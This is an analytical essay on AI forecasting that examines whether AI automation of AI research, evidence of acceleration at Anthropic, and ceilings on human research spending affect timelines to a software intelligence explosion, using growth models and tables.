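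The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed quickly in 2026, but in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier. Their preferred method takes the multiple by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracts 1 and extends the trend in the result. Going from 1.5 times normal speed to 2 times counts as one doubling, because the gain rises from 0.5 to 1.

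At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This is roughly an AI system that a company would choose over the world's best human research team if it could have only one. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

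Others reached similar dates that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. Todd projected that AI would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra (2026) gives an even earlier date in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She writes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

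| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Whitfill and colleagues | Month-long software tasks | 2029, or 2033 if computation slows |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | Months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
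| November 2026 | Todd | Nearly all research at Anthropic | End of 2027 |

The agreement among the November forecasts means less than it seems to, because the forecasters were all reacting to the same new evidence from one company. Forecasts that moved forward by a year or more in three months could also move back.

If any of the 2026 forecasts is right, AI will do most of the research before human spending reaches 0.6% of output. Spending could still reach a ceiling of 0.1% first, but that is less than twice what the field spends now. In 2023, by contrast, the median date for AGI in Davidson's simulations was 2043, about six years after spending that grew 25% a year would have reached 0.6% of output.

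### Why progress might slow around 2030

People often argue that advanced AI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer. Spending on chips, training runs and researchers can't grow faster than the economy forever, so progress should slow once that spending levels off as a share of output. AI therefore improves more in a year in the late 2020s than in a year in the late 2030s, which makes it more likely to reach any given milestone in the earlier year.

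Davidson's simplest calculation shows this effect for chips. At first, human investment increases the effective compute of the largest training run fivefold every year. Once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips that they use for one run, the yearly increase falls to 2.5-fold. Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, although synthetic data is already replacing some of it.

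A shortage of people could cause a slowdown, given how fast the laboratories are hiring. If Anthropic has about 2,650 people working on AI software and that number keeps growing 120% a year, like its total staff, then by spring 2030 the company would employ as many AI researchers as the whole world has today. The leading laboratories together, with 16,000 researchers and 40% annual growth, would reach that number in early 2033. Their hiring would have to slow before then, because many of the world's AI researchers are unsuitable or don't want to move. Further growth would then depend on training newcomers, which more money can't speed up much.

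This argument implies about the right date but only a small slowdown. If researchers' pay is 20% of research spending, cutting the growth of human research from 40% a year to 3% reduces the growth of research effort by 7.4 percentage points. The ceiling on computation, which spending will probably reach between 2030 and 2032, would reduce it by about 70 percentage points. A sharp slowdown around 2030 therefore depends mostly on chips.

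One reply is that AI will pay for its own expansion, as companies spend their growing revenue on more computation and use it to make better products. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

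But revenue is also limited by the size of the economy, so higher revenue supports a high ceiling and a fast approach to it but doesn't remove the limit. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If it grew tenfold each year, it would reach $6.8 trillion two years later and $68 trillion, about two-thirds of today's world output, the year after that. Its growth therefore has to slow before 2030.

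A better reply to the slowdown argument is that AI can itself add to research input. The argument assumes that research effort comes from people and experiments, and that nothing else will grow fast enough to replace them. If AI labour is already speeding up research, progress could accelerate even as hiring slows.

### Is AI already adding research input?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 the company had been improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past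 year as in the two years before.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when it includes models from other laboratories. METR also counted models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The result may not apply to messy work that is hard to grade.

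METR measured the acceleration but had to infer its cause. Its researchers confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance explained about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. If the pace doubled and 80% of that was due to AI, then AI sped up progress about 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

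Outsiders can't check the 80% figure properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. An acceleration by itself also doesn't show that AI is doing the research, because a new method can apparently speed up progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration in 2024 that seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering).

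Experiment compute is another possible cause, separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. He estimates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the formula he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute rises in proportion to labour, labour contributes 55% of the combined speedup, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

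Tadepalli's objection is reasonable, but it offers little support for a slowdown caused by a shortage of people, because neither extra AI labour nor extra compute comes from hiring. The objection does make the ceiling on compute more important, since an acceleration that depends on more experiments would fade when companies could no longer add chips so quickly.

Cotra estimates how much labour AI must have added to double the pace of progress:

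1. Better software is only one source of capability, alongside training computation, so software progress must have become about two to three times as fast.
2. Labour is only one input to software progress. If experiment compute matters equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She guesses that it is now about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report informally.

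By the earlier estimates, raising human research spending to 0.6% of output would increase the field's yearly research effort 2.3-fold, and raising spending to 2% would increase effort fourfold. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched its speedup from AI by hiring any number of people. If she is right, AI has already added more research labour at Anthropic than the hiring funded by this extra spending could.

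Her estimate depends on the weight given to labour. If that weight is 20%, as research spending suggests, making software progress two to three times as fast would require 32 to 243 times as much labour, far more than staff members report. Either labour matters more than its share of spending implies, or extra compute produced some of the gain.

METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training models. Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon could, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both are expectations about the future, and a slowdown could still come in 2030 even if no bottleneck appears within that year.

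### What did Anthropic say about its own threshold?

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to develop a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. The second counts only if automation, as opposed to more staff or computation, plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

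On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." In the filing, Anthropic didn't identify those future models or say how much acceleration it expects or when. A day earlier, the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. That model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

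Estimated acceleration was already close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than twofold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

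Anthropic has a reason to act on expectations. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would respond late. But Anthropic's announcement is weaker evidence of how much AI contributes today than METR's measurements are. The announcement rests partly on forecasts, and the public has seen too little of those forecasts to assess it.

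### What does the ceiling do to a forecast?

A ceiling slows progress only once spending reaches it, so a ceiling that spending would reach in 2037 has no effect if AI can do the research by 2028. If the research turns out to be much harder to automate, people will have to do more of it after spending reaches the ceiling, when progress is slower and each remaining step takes longer than the last.

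Without a ceiling, a forecaster more cautious than those above might see a 50% chance that AI can do the research within four years and a 90% chance that it can within 20. Suppose that people do all the research until AI can do it, that only better software is missing, and that spending grows 25% a year until it reaches the ceiling and 3% a year afterwards. Spending would reach a ceiling of 0.6% of output in 10.5 years, or a ceiling of 0.2% in 5.5 years. The table shows how many years from now the probability that AI can do the research reaches each level.

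| Chance that AI can do the research | No ceiling | Ceiling of 0.6% | Ceiling of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 75% | 8 years | 8 years | 8.8 years |
| 85% | 13 years | 13.8 years | 22 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 36 years | 62 years |

The median is the same in every column, and the 75% date moves by less than a year even with the low ceiling. The 90% date moves by 16 years with the central ceiling and by 42 with the low one. A forecaster therefore has to account for the ceiling when reporting an average or a 90% range, but not when reporting only a median.

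Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), part of AI 2027, has a similar pattern. It estimates how long each advance would take a fixed number of human researchers working without AI help. Starting from AI that matches the best human programmers, it gives a 15% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would need no further work, and a median of four years otherwise. Humans would then need 19 years to reach AI vastly better than any human researcher, and another 95 to reach superintelligence.

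With AI doing much of the work, the forecast's median for the whole sequence was about a year. A ceiling on human investment could hardly lengthen that, because the forecast already assumed no growth in the number of researchers. But its 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence was June 2027 to beyond 2100. Growth in human research could matter in the latest cases, where AI hasn't sped up research enough to overcome the growing difficulty of that research.

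The delays in the example are also close to the maximum, because it assumes that people do all the research. If their work instead has a weight of 20% and experiment compute keeps tripling every year, the central ceiling moves the 90% date from 20 years to only 20.4 years. If compute has reached its own ceiling and grows 23% a year throughout, the date moves to about 21 years.

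## What does the ceiling do once AI does part of the research?

The more of the research AI does, the less a ceiling on human research slows progress. In a simple model where AI does half the work, the ceiling reduces software growth by about a third, compared with almost nine-tenths when people do everything. The effect fades more slowly if the tasks left to people delay the rest, and disappears once no tasks are left to people.

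### When AI does all the research

A ceiling on human investment could delay a software intelligence explosion but can't rule one out, because the definition of such an explosion already holds human labour fixed. Whether progress would speed up by itself depends on r, the returns to software research.

The condition follows from the growth law used earlier, dA/dt = S × A^φ. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the quality of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research input S is then C × A, where C is the computation that runs them. Substituting this and dividing by A gives

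growth rate of software = C × A^φ.

With C fixed, growth speeds up as software improves if φ is above zero, or equivalently if r is above 1, since r = 1/(1 − φ). With a parallelisation penalty, r × λ has to be above 1. Most published estimates of r already include the penalty.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which one AI researcher writes a paper a month. After two papers, software has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress is slowing, and r is about 0.63. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and the third just over one. In that case r is about 1.7, and the formula reaches infinity after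 eight months. The dividing line between slowing down and speeding up is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

The size of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the parallelisation penalty strongly affects how quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They use a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress 2.6-fold. That is the opposite of a penalty and seems implausible. If λ were 0.6 and the overall returns were the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years. Under Forethought's median assumptions, which also hold experiment compute fixed, each doubling initially takes 97% as long as the last, so progress barely accelerates.

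### When people and AI share the work

Before full automation, human research still matters. A simple way to combine it with AI labour is

research effort = L^(1−f) × (AC)^f,

where L is human research input and f is the automated share. The growth rate of effort is then (1 − f)gL + f(gA + gC), where gL, gA and gC are the growth rates of human research, software and computation. In steady growth, software grows r times as fast as effort. Software therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives

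gA = r[(1 − f)gL + f × gC] / (1 − rf).

This holds as long as rf is below 1. The table assumes that computation for AI researchers grows 40% a year, which is slower than computation has grown recently but faster than it would grow once chip spending reached its own ceiling. The table uses r = 1 to keep rf below 1 in every row.

| Automated share | Software growth if human research grows 25% | Software growth if human research grows 3% | Reduction |
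|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 38% | 16% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 185% | 163% | 12% |

The percentages in the last column are the same for any r that keeps rf below 1, because r changes both growth rates in the same proportion. The absolute loss, however, is 22 percentage points of growth in every row. With r = 1.25, it rises with automation, from 27.5 points when people do all the work to 37 when AI does half. People have less direct influence on research as AI does more of it, but any improvement they make also improves the AI researchers, which multiplies its effect. The proportional loss shrinks with automation only because other factors make software grow faster.

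The main remaining reason is that companies keep adding chips. At an automated share of one half, the ceiling reduces software growth by 19% if computation grows 92% a year and by 46% if it grows 23%. If computation doesn't grow, the reduction is 88% at any automated share, as long as rf stays below 1. Human research is then the only input that grows independently of software progress, so all lasting growth depends on it.

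These are long-run rates, and software progress would slow to them gradually. With half the research automated, it would take about 2.4 years to slow halfway to its long-run rate. The automated share is unlikely to stay the same for that long, given how quickly it has been rising at Anthropic, so the full slowdown might never happen.

Once rf passes 1, there is no steady rate of growth, and progress accelerates even if human research and computation both stop growing. This happens when AI does 80% of the research if r = 1.25, and 50% if r = 2. If r is below 1, it never happens, even under full automation.

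Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition by adding up feedback loops. They measure AI capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. They base the estimate on how much AI companies say AI helps their engineers.

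That is 60% of what the condition requires, so rf in the formula above is about 0.6. With r = 1.25, the automated share would be about 0.48, and the ceiling would reduce software growth by roughly 35%. This may still overstate the role of people, because the formula leaves out experiment compute, which grows without them.

### When the remaining tasks hold up the rest

The formula above has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people. This assumption is too optimistic if each project needs something only people can do, such as choosing which results to trust. Ten million AI systems that write code would then spend much of their time waiting for people to do their part.

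Davidson gives a formula for how much automation helps in that case. If AI automates a fraction x of research tasks, it multiplies research effort by at least

1/(1 − x)

and at most

1/(1 − x)^3.

Automating half the tasks multiplies research effort by between 2 and 8. Effort doubles if people move to the remaining half, spending twice as much time on each task, and AI keeps pace on the automated half. Unlimited AI labour could add at most a further fourfold gain. Automating 20% of tasks raises effort between 1.25-fold and 2-fold, and automating 75% raises it between 4-fold and 64-fold. The upper end of each range is the lower end cubed, because Davidson assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is two-thirds.

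The upper limits matter because AI labour could soon be abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI took as much computing power to run as today's systems. They divide the number of tokens (pieces of text) the company can generate each day by the number an AI system uses to do a day's worth of human research. The low end is more than 100 times the roughly 16,000 people who work on AI software at all the leading laboratories, although OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to use all its chips this way.

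The next table assumes that AI labour is 100 times human labour. The last two columns show how much more slowly research effort grows when growth in human research falls from 25% to 3% a year, before any feedback from better software.

| Share of tasks automated | Research effort (people alone = 1) | Limit with unlimited AI | Loss of growth, elasticity of two-thirds | Loss of growth, elasticity of 1 |
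|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 | 2 | 21.7 points | 17.6 points |
| 50% | 6.6 | 8 | 20 points | 11 points |
| 80% | 39 | 125 | 12.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 95% | 93 | 8,000 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |

When AI does half the tasks, the ceiling holds research back almost as much as it did before automation. Effort is already near its limit of 8, so extra AI labour adds very little, and research can grow only with more people or if AI learns to do more of their tasks. People's influence drops sharply only after AI has taken over most of the work. With weaker complementarity, shown in the last column, their influence falls steadily from the start.

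### How fast do the human tasks have to shrink?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli works out how quickly AI must take over the remaining tasks for an explosion to happen. His model holds the numbers of researchers and chips fixed, and better AI technology helps research in two ways. AI can do tasks that only people could do before, which he calls capability, and each chip gets more done on the tasks AI already does, which he calls efficiency.

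If AI labour were unlimited, the most research that L people could support would be

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at two-thirds, this is Davidson's upper limit. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6 instead of 3.

Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of tasks only people can do by μ% and raises the output of each chip by η%. An explosion then requires both

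λμ > (1 − σ)β and λη > β,

where λ is the parallelisation exponent and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The more the tasks depend on each other (the lower σ is), the faster the human-only share has to shrink.

Neither making AI cheaper nor teaching it new tasks is enough alone. If AI becomes cheaper but learns no new tasks, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of research. If it learns new tasks without becoming cheaper, companies have to spread the same chips over more work. For example, if AI labour only equals human labour, total research can be at most twice what people would do alone, however many tasks AI has learned.

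No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the share that only humans can do from METR's time horizons. He assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and fits a curve to the lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to software.

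Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns, which must be above 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Efficiency alone was too slow in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support one.

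On these estimates, a ceiling on human research would make little difference. Software progress alone reduces the human-only share by more than two-thirds each year, which raises the limit on research at a continuous rate of almost 300% a year. Growth in the number of researchers adds to that rate, so a ceiling that slows this growth from 25% to 3% a year would lower the total from about 323% to 301%. If AI stopped learning new tasks, the same ceiling would cut the limit's growth from 25% to 3%.

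The capability estimate is the weaker part of the argument. Task length may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI, since deciding which research direction to pursue might take an expert an hour and still be beyond an AI system that can write code for a week. The estimate also assumes that the curve holds for projects much longer than those METR timed. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which research tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

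The efficiency estimate is uncertain too. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 92% a year by research labour growth of 86% a year, which he bases on staff numbers at leading laboratories. If the laboratories as a group grew only 40% a year, as estimated earlier, both returns would more than double. But one of his four sources for efficiency counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and it gives growth of 9% a year. Using that figure alone would reduce the efficiency returns to about 0.1.

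### How large is the first jump?

Progress could become much faster when AI takes over the research, even if it doesn't keep accelerating afterwards. Forethought considers AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900. Davidson and Houlden used several methods to estimate how much faster software would improve than it did between 2020 and 2024.

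| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the overall effect | 10-fold |
| Asking them about each source of speed-up separately | 28-fold |
| Asking researchers how much a smaller compute budget would slow them down | 21-fold |
| AI 2027's analysis of specific gains | 5-fold for a superhuman programmer, 417-fold for a superhuman researcher |
| A simple growth model | 15-fold |

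In the growth model, 900 times the labour makes progress only 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate work and share the same experiment compute. Making each of them think 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5-fold, a larger gain because faster thinking causes no extra duplication.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. Weaker AI systems will probably have sped up research and found many of the easier improvements before full automation. A version of the model in which AI's contribution builds up over five years still gives about a 60% chance of at least three years of overall AI progress within one year.

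A jump of this size would outweigh most of a ceiling's effects. After ten years at the ceiling, software would be improving at about a third of its earlier rate. An 8-fold speedup would then make progress almost three times as fast as before the ceiling, while a 2-fold speedup would leave it about 30% slower. The relative jump would also be slightly larger than without a ceiling, because the same number of AI systems would be added to a smaller human workforce. If the ceiling had halved that workforce, the growth model implies a jump about 23% larger.

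### What if investment has already reached the ceiling?

A takeoff can be faster if companies can still increase their spending when it starts. In 2023 Davidson estimated that developers could increase the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, but that by 2030 they would be able to increase it only 10-fold to 100-fold. If the most capable systems needed just 100 times as much effective compute as those at the start of takeoff, developers could get much of that increase by using more of the existing chips. Developers who had already reached the limit on that share would have to wait for better software or more chips.

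The equivalent effect for human research is small, because companies can't hire and train people quickly enough. If takeoff lasts two years, a field whose human research was still growing 25% a year would finish with about 55% more human input than a field at its ceiling. That is a modest advantage when AI might be multiplying research labour by 100 or more.

A ceiling on human research could even make takeoff faster once it begins. In the model from the forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, takeoff starts when AI reaches a fixed level of capability, and capability depends on investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. If software research has been slow, developers reach that level later, with more chips and worse software. AI then has more software improvements left to find and more chips to use in finding them.

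When simulated developers used up their spare investment three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed of takeoff more than doubled, from 24 tenfold increases in effective compute a year to 52. Most of the change came from the assumption that a developer with a larger training computer can run more AI researchers on it afterwards. Without that assumption, the peak rose only from 25.5 to 28. If investment would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway, spending the money sooner made no difference.

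The author calls the numbers illustrative, and several of the model's parameters are close to arbitrary. A commenter on the post objected that spare investment isn't fixed but grows as the world makes more AI chips, so raising spending early gives it less time to build up. The direction of the effect on software is more convincing than its size, since a slower human search leaves more to find.

### What if AI makes the world richer?

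The ceiling is a share of world output, so its dollar value rises faster if AI speeds up economic growth. In Davidson's example, economic growth rises from 3% a year to 7%, which adds four percentage points to the growth of spending on the largest training run. Spending on researchers at the ceiling would also grow four points faster. If output grew more than 25% a year, research spending would grow faster than Davidson expected it to before it reached the ceiling, even at a fixed share of output.

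Much of this money would probably go into higher pay, since economic growth doesn't create more people. AI could free people for research by taking over their jobs. Davidson's model assumes that workers move to the remaining tasks immediately, but many would need retraining, and AI might learn the new tasks before they finished.

Extra money for chips is more useful than extra money for people, because factories can eventually make more chips. Suppose AI does half the research, and faster economic growth adds four percentage points to the annual growth of both human research and computation at the ceiling. Under the earlier formula, software growth rises by 19%, or by only 9% if higher pay absorbs all the extra money for people. This feedback is also slower than the feedback from better software, since companies have to build factories and data centres before the money gives them more computation.

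### Would an explosion fizzle without outside inputs?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. Each generation of AIs that do research would then improve the next by less than the previous one did, and progress would slow unless people kept adding chips or other inputs.

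The strongest evidence for this view is that some past software gains depended on training runs getting larger. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r may therefore be too high if the number of chips is fixed. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that software can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time needed for each round of improvement also shrinks towards zero. If each round of research and training took at least three months, software would still be finite at every date, however much each round improved it. Progress could still accelerate dramatically and be faster than exponential.

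Forethought replies that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Allowing for this barely changed its results. But if the delay came from people checking whether a new system was safe, hiring more AI researchers wouldn't shorten it, so raising the ceiling wouldn't help much.

Even if progress fizzles, it could be very fast first. Forethought gives an example with r at 0.7, where software initially doubles in a month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought's central estimate of r, adjusted for fixed computation, is higher, at slightly above 1, although its range extends well below 1.

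Computation is unlikely to stop growing. If AI did all the research, r were 0.7 and computation grew 23% a year, the earlier formula implies that software would eventually grow 54% a year, doubling every 1.3 years. Human research would not affect that rate, because no tasks would require it.

The ceiling on people would matter more if automation stopped just before AI could do every task. In the example where AI did 95% of the tasks and had 100 times as much labour as people, human research had a weight of only 11%. If AI labour then grew another 100-fold but AI still couldn't do the last 5% of tasks, that weight would rise back to 55%. More than half of any slowdown in the growth of human research would again carry over to research as a whole.
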